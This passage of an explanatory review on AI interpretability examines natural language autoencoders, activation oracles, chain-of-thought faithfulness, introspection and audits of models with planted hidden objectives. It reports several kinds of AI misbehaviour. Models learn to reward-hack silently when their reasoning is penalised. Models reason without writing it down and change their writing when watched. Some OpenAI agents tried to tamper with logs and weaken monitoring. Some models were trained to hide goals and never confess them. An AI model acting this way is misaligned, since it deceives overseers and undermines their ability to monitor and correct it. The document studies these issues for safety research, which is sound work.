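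Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if the verbaliser makes it at several neighbouring words. They therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and place little weight on single statements. This is sensible, but repeated claims are not independent evidence, because the same verbaliser may make the same mistake on similar activations. Deleting true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

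Zhang and Turner tested how much the text depends on the warm start. They trained one autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B normally, and another on guesses that Claude had made deliberately false. The normal autoencoder had an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the normal one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. The normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims had fallen from 21% after the warm start, even as its reconstruction improved. Both autoencoders' claims were far less accurate than those of Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61.

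Dingeto's audit helps explain how this is possible. He changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder, and could show that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of those claims. His test probably misses some, but the reconstruction seems to depend far more on the general topic than on the details.

Further training may reduce the number of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbaliser learned to make vague claims instead.

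The descriptions can also contain information that is missing from the model's own answers. Bazzani and Mossing had the small model Qwen3-8B guess when a passage was written or what an essay writer's native language was. Its guesses were usually better when it was given the verbaliser's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations than when it was given the text itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models trained to conceal a word. They gave the verbaliser the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

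### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that even a successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains anything. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about the words identifies the activation, while the part about softening bad news is a claim about what the activation does. If the words are enough for the reconstructor, it will do equally well if the verbaliser omits the claim about softening or writes instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it gets credit for bringing the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

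Denamganaï's experiments support the distinction. He had a language model make near-copies of short, true accounts of conversations, with one or two false details in each copy. Another language model then had to pick out the true account using only a verbaliser's description of one activation. Its score was scaled so that 0% matched its result with a description from the wrong conversation and 100% was a perfect result. It scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When the false accounts came from other conversations instead, it scored 73% for Qwen. The descriptions were therefore much better at identifying a conversation than at getting its details right.

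He also tested whether the verbaliser's descriptions would reveal what had influenced the model's answer. Some prompts contained a hint to the answer of a multiple-choice question, and he ran the model without the hint to see whether it had made a difference. A linear probe on Qwen's activations could partly detect whether the hint had mattered, ranking 73% of pairs correctly on one set of questions. None of the 465 descriptions mentioned a hint, but Denamganaï read the activations at only one point in each prompt, so the verbaliser might have mentioned it elsewhere.

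Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with real conversations in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a certain change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to a verbaliser didn't improve Claude's predictions. The verbaliser's descriptions almost always covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

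In the steering experiments, editing a description changed what the model did, which seems to answer Šekrst and Geld. The couplet is weak evidence, though, because the edited text contained the word "mouse". Steering may simply have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. The experiment that rewarded even numbers avoids this problem because the researchers changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The user had asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 had almost always given an even one, but it gave odd numbers more often after the edit. Random steering of the same kind had less effect. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

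Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited words only pointed the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the model's later behaviour, not the reconstruction score, tested the claim. They are right about the score, but the reconstructor also makes the behavioural test easy to run, because it can turn any edited sentence into a change to the model's activations. A researcher could change "soften bad news" to "deliver bad news bluntly" and see whether the replies become blunter. If the edit hardly changes the reconstructed activation, the score doesn't support that part of the description. Šekrst and Geld recommend much the same procedure, so their objection counts against using the reconstruction score as evidence for an explanation, but not against using descriptions to find explanations worth testing.

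They also argue that independent tests are missing where people most need them, for example when a model may suspect it is being tested but not say so. This seems too pessimistic. Researchers could change "this is a safety test" to "this is a real user" in the description and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a difference between activations. If the model behaved worse, the state would have the influence that the description implies, even if nobody could say whether it was a belief. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because steering failed about half the time with the couplet even though there is other good evidence that Claude models plan rhymes.

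### Asking the activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In these examples, the oracle answered questions about an instruction hidden in the prompt, answered yes-or-no questions, or predicted the text before or after the activation. Training took 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed about 576 GPU-hours, on slightly older chips, for the trial-and-error phase of training an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model.

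With an oracle, a researcher can ask about a specific point directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and repeats it with the two options reversed in case their order affects the answer. But someone has to think of the question first, and in the case of the Russian replies, nobody would have known to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The question also suggests an answer, so a "yes" from an oracle is weaker evidence than the same statement from an unprompted verbaliser. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

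A correct answer can mislead too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and work out the answer from that, in which case the model under study might never have reached the same conclusion. Verbalisers have the same weakness, since they are also complete language models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check, and reports that an oracle's stated confidence can be a very poor guide to whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle fails to report, so a "no" is not conclusive either.

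## The model's own account of its reasons

People can also find out why a language model did something by reading what it wrote or asking it, without training a second model to read its activations. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought. It may explain its answer afterwards, when asked. Or it may report on its own internal states, which researchers call introspection. All three read like a person's account of their reasons, but each is connected to the model's behaviour in a different way.

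### How the words could be connected to the cause

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a chain of thought can affect the answer. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which writes "high debt, so the score is 30" and refuses the applicant. An engineer can change the 30 to 70 and let the model continue. If it now approves her, the decision depended on the written score. If it still refuses, the written score made no difference. A model may have to write down intermediate results on a long problem because it can't do all the steps at once, but on an easy problem it may have determined the answer before writing any reasoning.

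Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a case where its chain of thought worked backwards from the user's answer. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The attribution graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer, which the model had in effect divided by 5. The written steps were coherent but did not mention the user's influence.

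An explanation requested after an answer can't have caused that answer. It can still be faithful if the model draws on the same information to explain as it did to decide, for instance because its attention layers can still read the earlier activations. But the model can also infer a likely reason from the question and the answer, as an outside observer could. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Its attribution graph showed separate pathways instead, so the explanation was a confabulation, meaning a fluent but false account.

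An introspective report is faithful only if the state it describes helped cause the report. A model that writes "I feel uncertain" may be repeating a phrase that people use in similar situations, whether or not its activations represent uncertainty.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of self-reports is the hint experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue. The result is

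mention rate = (switches in which the model mentions the cue) / (all switches to the cued option).

Some switches happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose 40 of 100 answers switch to the cued option and the model mentions the cue in 10 of those cases, a rate of 25%. If 5 answers would have switched without any cue, the cue caused only about 35 switches, and the rate is closer to 29%. A model can also mention a cue without reporting that it affected the answer. For example, it can write "the user suggests C, but I will check for myself" and then choose C because of the suggestion.

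Miles Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Their cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues and gave other reasons for the wrong answers. This was strong evidence against trusting such explanations. However, a pattern in the order of the options might influence a model that has no internal feature for it, and the model would then have nothing to report.

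That excuse is less plausible for the hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Some of these hints stated an answer outright, for example as a professor's opinion. The paper also tested a newer type of model, trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

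The test has become less informative for more recent models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it works only when the cue changes a model's answers, which is increasingly rare. If a cue changes only three answers, a model that discloses cues half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of a mention rate of zero. Anthropic acknowledged in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

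### Predicting the answer to a similar question

Mayne and colleagues therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took case descriptions from seven public datasets, covering subjects such as heart patients, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas about a car that can't avoid killing someone. A model answers a yes-or-no question about one case and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, then guesses what the first model will say about a second case that differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Both cases come from the same dataset, so the differences between them occur in real data.

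The measure is the normalised simulatability gain,

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations make predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five predictors. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). Results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the closed models showed no clear trend.

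An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened about 15% of the time for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% of the time for the leading companies' models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

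When models judged people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common if they differed in sex, race or age. These wider results don't support the impression from the example that models hide a bias about sex. The explanations seem to fail mostly because the models describe their use of relevant information badly. The explanations were also much less useful for moral dilemmas (an NSG of 6%) than for diabetes (43%).

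No explanation could have reached an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%. The real predictors scored 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

An explanation might also help a predictor simply by being sensible, without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models, and the drop was statistically clear in all five families. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That is a fair reading, but the replacement explanations were still about nine-tenths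 as useful. Most of what a predictor learns from a model's explanation could therefore have come from another capable model, probably because the models judge such cases in similar ways.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The hint experiments make self-explanations look untrustworthy, and the predictive test makes them look fairly useful. Both can be true of the same model.

Suppose the lender's language model decides almost every application based on job and debt, but approves anyone whose file says a director recommended them. Its explanations mention only job and debt. In a predictive test on 1,000 pairs of real files, an observer gets 700 right without the explanations and 940 with them, an NSG of 80%. Recommendations are so rare that they hardly affect this score. A researcher then adds a recommendation to 100 refused applications. The model approves all of them and never mentions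 the recommendation, so the mention rate is 0%.

Conversely, a model would score 100% in the hint experiment and close to zero in the predictive test if it mentioned every recommendation but otherwise wrote only that it had weighed the circumstances carefully.

The hint experiment measures whether a model discloses one influence in cases where that influence is known to matter. The predictive test averages over all the influences that vary in the chosen data. The average is more useful to an applicant with an ordinary file, while an auditor who suspects favouritism needs the hint experiment. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average can't give the guarantees safety-critical uses require. They leave open whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to misreport.

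### Reports about internal states

Mayne and colleagues' comparison between models is indirect evidence of self-knowledge. A more direct test is to change an internal state and see whether the model's report changes with it. Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

He first recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing. Naming the concept proves little, because the added pattern would make words about shouting more likely even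 if the model noticed nothing. But the model sometimes wrote that it noticed something before it had written any such word, so it could not have inferred this from its own text.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the transcript. The experiment also shows that a report can draw on a real internal state and still be wrong about what happened, since the model had never chosen the word.

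A 20% success rate shows that some introspection occurs, but it is much too low to rely on any single report. The planted patterns were also unusually simple. A report such as "I refused because I thought the user was lying" describes a cause as well as a state, and noticing a planted word doesn't show that a model can identify causes.

### When training changes the text and not the behaviour

Training can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Suppose a model earns 1 point whenever its code passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the tests, always passes. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. The table shows the average reward with no penalty, with a 0.5-point penalty for writing about the shortcut, and with the same penalty for taking it.

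| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for the words | Penalty for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, the model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. If mentioning the shortcut is penalised, the model gets the most reward by taking it without mentioning it. If taking the shortcut is penalised instead, the model gets the most reward by solving the task honestly, provided the grader can recognise shortcuts from the code. If the grader recognises only half of them, a shortcut earns 0.75 whether or not the model mentions it, which is still more than an honest solution earns.

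Google analysed an existing training run to see what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

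Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there would be 126, of which 46 would be silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

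The run was small and not part of training any released model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run, although two runs are limited evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the same effect in a 2025 experiment. When they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without stating its intention.

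Developers can reduce the problem by grading only what the model does. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recommends this because a model under pressure to write acceptable reasoning may learn to trick the grader. The speaker concedes that an earlier stage of the same training, in which the model imitates example responses, puts some pressure on the reasoning.

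### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Even if nobody penalises the reasoning text, a model may become able to work without it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving. The monitor is usually another AI model that reviews the system's actions and reasoning text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

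In one of AISI's tests, a model has to solve maths problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models only solved problems estimated to take up to about 6 minutes. The test shows that Astra can do substantial reasoning without writing any of it down, so people monitoring the text can no longer assume that a plan of that difficulty would appear there. It doesn't show that Astra conceals its reasoning in ordinary use.

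Lindsey writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind has said the same of Gemini 4 Argon compared with its predecessors.

AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out without being told to. Cheng notes that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, controls its chain of thought better than any current model on one test. That test didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time.

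Some models also write differently when someone might be reading. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one AISI test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues also saw occasional signs that models recognised they were being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. If a model adapts its reasoning to an audience, hint experiments and predictive tests may measure how it explains itself when observed, which could differ from how it explains itself at other times.

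AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the company's monitoring, and this was explicit in their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in tampering with the reasoning itself. Written reasoning can therefore still expose misconduct, but reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was when models had to write more of their reasoning down.

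## How explanations are tested

Anyone can check an explanation of the lender's four-parameter formula against the formula itself. With a large network, nobody knows the true explanation, which is why people want an explanation method. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, for example by checking whether an explanation changes when the model does, or whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers, as in the predictive test of self-explanations. Any of these tests can accept a wrong explanation, and some can also reject a correct one.

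### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed a check for heatmaps. If a heatmap shows what a trained network relies on, replacing the network's parameters with random numbers should change the heatmap. The researchers replaced the parameters one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

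When the researchers scrambled the model's upper layers, plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that draws crisp outlines of objects, still produced much the same picture. Its heatmaps looked convincing largely because they traced edges in the photograph. The same weakness appeared in the watermark experiments.

Later critics thought the check was too harsh. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of pictures and tasks rather than from the methods. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, heatmaps for two very different networks may both highlight the object. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Strongly active units in those lower layers will probably still contribute strongly to the scrambled network's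 output, so even a faithful heatmap should keep some of its old shape.

The check is also too lenient, because a method that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would pass. Scrambling the network would completely change the method's heatmap.

Researchers can randomize the explanation method instead of the model. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on two common measures, one based on probes and one on editing the model's behaviour. This result counts against the measures at least as much as against the autoencoders, because a score that random features can reach is not evidence that training found the right features.

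### Deleting what is supposed to matter

A more direct test is to delete the features that an explanation names and see what happens to the output. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two versions for text in 2020:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Here, s is the model's score for the answer it gave, x is the full input, and R is the set of words or other features in the explanation. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall when R is removed from the input. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the score should stay close to its original value when the input contains only R.

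These two criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another lender gives everyone 10 points, adds 20 for a stable job, and 30 for having savings or a guarantor, with nothing extra for having both. An applicant with all three gets 60 points. One explanation of her score names her savings, and another names her job.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
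|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Job | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

Her savings are the better explanation by sufficiency, but her job is the better one by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. Savings alone are worth more points than a job alone, but she would lose no points without her savings because her guarantor would still earn her the same 30 points.

A lender's model can sensibly score an applicant without savings, because such applicants exist. But deleting half the words of a letter or blanking out part of a photograph may produce an input unlike anything in a model's training data. If the score then drops sharply, the cause could be either the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input.

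One remedy is to train the model on such inputs, as Steerling was trained with hidden words. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work did something similar by fine-tuning a finished model. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the supposedly important features from the training data as well, then retraining. But retraining produces a different model. If most people with savings also have a guarantor, a lender's model retrained without savings data might be almost as accurate as the old one, even if the old one relied heavily on savings.

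### Choosing between criteria

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals also occur with a third criterion, infidelity. Infidelity applies to attributions. It is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)².

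They construct one model and one input for which any two of the three criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Criteria for testing explanations differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model to each of them, and how to combine the results. Eight published criteria fit this scheme and fall into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation reward attributions that track changes in the model's score. Comprehensiveness and two related measures reward explanations whose named features change the score when disturbed. Sufficiency and two others reward explanations whose named features keep the score up by themselves or leave the remaining features with little effect.

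Even within one criterion, the choice of altered inputs can reverse a ranking. For the applicant with a job, savings and a guarantor, one set of attributions is 20, 0 and 0, which is what she would lose by losing each feature separately. Another is 20, 15 and 15, the Shapley values when the baseline is an applicant with none of the three. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the infidelity is 0 for the separate losses and 150 for the Shapley values. If the tester removes every possible combination, it is about 257 for the separate losses and 129 for the Shapley values. The final number alone does not show which combinations the tester tried.

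Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and "savings" could mean either that her savings were enough or that they were necessary. They advise against looking for one correct criterion. Anyone testing an explanation should state the three choices and justify them by the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose.

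Shanklin and colleagues try this on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give people who are refused a loan. The procedure calculates Shapley values against an approved reference applicant and reports the largest. Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for using a reference applicant who only just qualifies, since the refusal notice should show people where they fell short. The procedure allows this, although the bank's researchers used a much more favourable profile in their example.

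They find no equally clear answer for factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to a risk score only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives the interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a full answer either, because it misses penalties that go away only when two factors change together.

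The advice to state and justify the choices is sound, but the justification means much more if a company commits to a criterion before it sees the results. A company that measures its explanations by eight criteria can usually find a respectable argument for the one on which they did best.

### Guarantees for neuron labels

Researchers also measure any criterion on a limited sample of inputs, so a good score may be luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) calculates how much luck can matter when researchers label neurons in image models. They usually take a list of concepts, such as "cat", and label each neuron with the concept that best matches its activity on a set of test pictures.

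Their guarantee assumes that the list is finite and that the pictures are independent random draws. Suppose the measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of pictures on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every label on the list is within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy, where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of pictures. The chosen label is therefore at most 2r worse than the best label on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 5%, r is 0.023, so the label is within about five percentage points of the best.

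This is less impressive for rare concepts. If a neuron is active on 5% of pictures and a concept is present in 0.1%, the two agree on at least 94.9% of pictures, even if they never occur together. Accuracy therefore hardly distinguishes a right label from a wrong one, despite its tight guarantee. A more informative measure is the chance that the neuron responds more strongly to a random picture with the concept than to a random one without it. In the same example, the margin for that measure is 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.023 for accuracy. Reducing it to 0.023 would take about a thousand times as many pictures.

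Yan and colleagues also repeat the labelling on resampled versions of the picture set. This gives each neuron a set of possible labels, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one.

These guarantees cover only sampling error. Yan and colleagues warn of an X-ray model in which a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to one hospital's markings. If the markings and the opacity appear together in the test pictures, more pictures of the same kind will only make the wrong label look more certain. The best label on the list may also describe the neuron poorly, and several labels can fit equally well, just as different circuits can pass the same tests.

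### Planting the answer

To have a known answer to check explanations against, researchers can train a model to have a particular fault, then ask investigators who don't know the fault to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the results of one such test by Samuel Marks and colleagues.

Researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and made up 52 errors in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Claude on invented documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of separate habits. Finally, they trained it never to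 admit this aim.

Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to some of its training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had no training data, did not. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", then searched the active features until one led to training documents about reward-model errors.

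Marks and colleagues found the documents equally well by typing the same prompt into an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, which undercuts the impression that the autoencoder had extracted a secret from the model. The autoencoder did better than the search when they started from a symptom, an omelette recipe that contained chocolate. Searching the data with the recipe returned only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a contest between four teams.

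Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a similar model to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to test their natural language autoencoders. The agent succeeded if it established that the model's odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. The effect of the autoencoders' descriptions depended on what else the agent could see.

| Training data available to the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% success with the descriptions, under 3% without them |
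| Only the early text, which includes the invented documents | Searching the data works well, and the descriptions add nothing |
| All of it | The descriptions raise the success rate |

The percentages come from Anthropic's own summary. Agents with only the early text did better than agents with everything, because those with everything mostly looked for the fault in the later stages of training. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help at any level of access. Their features showed single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model errors. The descriptions helped agents connect a habit to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits found.

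A success rate of 12% to 15% is a real improvement for investigators who have no training data, but it is low. If runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one correct report about three-quarters of the time, but the investigator would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

Some features of the set-up also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model errors, and descriptions of a later layer never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model being investigated, which had been trained on the invented documents, so it may have got the secret from its own parameters even though the autoencoder's own training text did not include those documents. This makes the success weaker evidence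 that each description was faithful to its activation, though that doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants the answer.

### Many planted faults

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, to avoid relying on a single model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests or praising only Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they used two methods of planting it, example conversations or invented documents, and two methods of training the model not to confess, the tougher of which also explicitly penalised confessions.

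An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The table shows the overall results for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
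| Dictating the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to generate a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, they were no better than ordinary conversation. None of the three requires access to activations.

Tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. They made little difference on comparable models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the tougher training. The agent sometimes failed to understand evidence it already had. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its answers. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept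 asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A poor result can mean that the method revealed nothing, or that the investigator couldn't use what it revealed. A good result may depend on how the behavior was planted in the model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, a larger difference than most of the tools made.

### From planted goals to natural ones

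These methods would mainly be used to find goals that nobody planted, which are probably harder to find for several reasons. Three of the four human teams succeeded by finding a small set of documents that explained everything, but Anthropic warns that real faults may have no such source. Sheshadri and colleagues add that brief training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a goal that develops over all of training may be more spread out.

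Planting a fault can damage the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published collections of model organisms, which are models with planted behaviours. Some of the models had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. In one collection, developers had trained models to answer only "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car, and when a user asked one of them for its reasons, it gave none. If an investigator learns nothing from questioning such a model, that is weak evidence about how well the same questions would work on an undamaged one.

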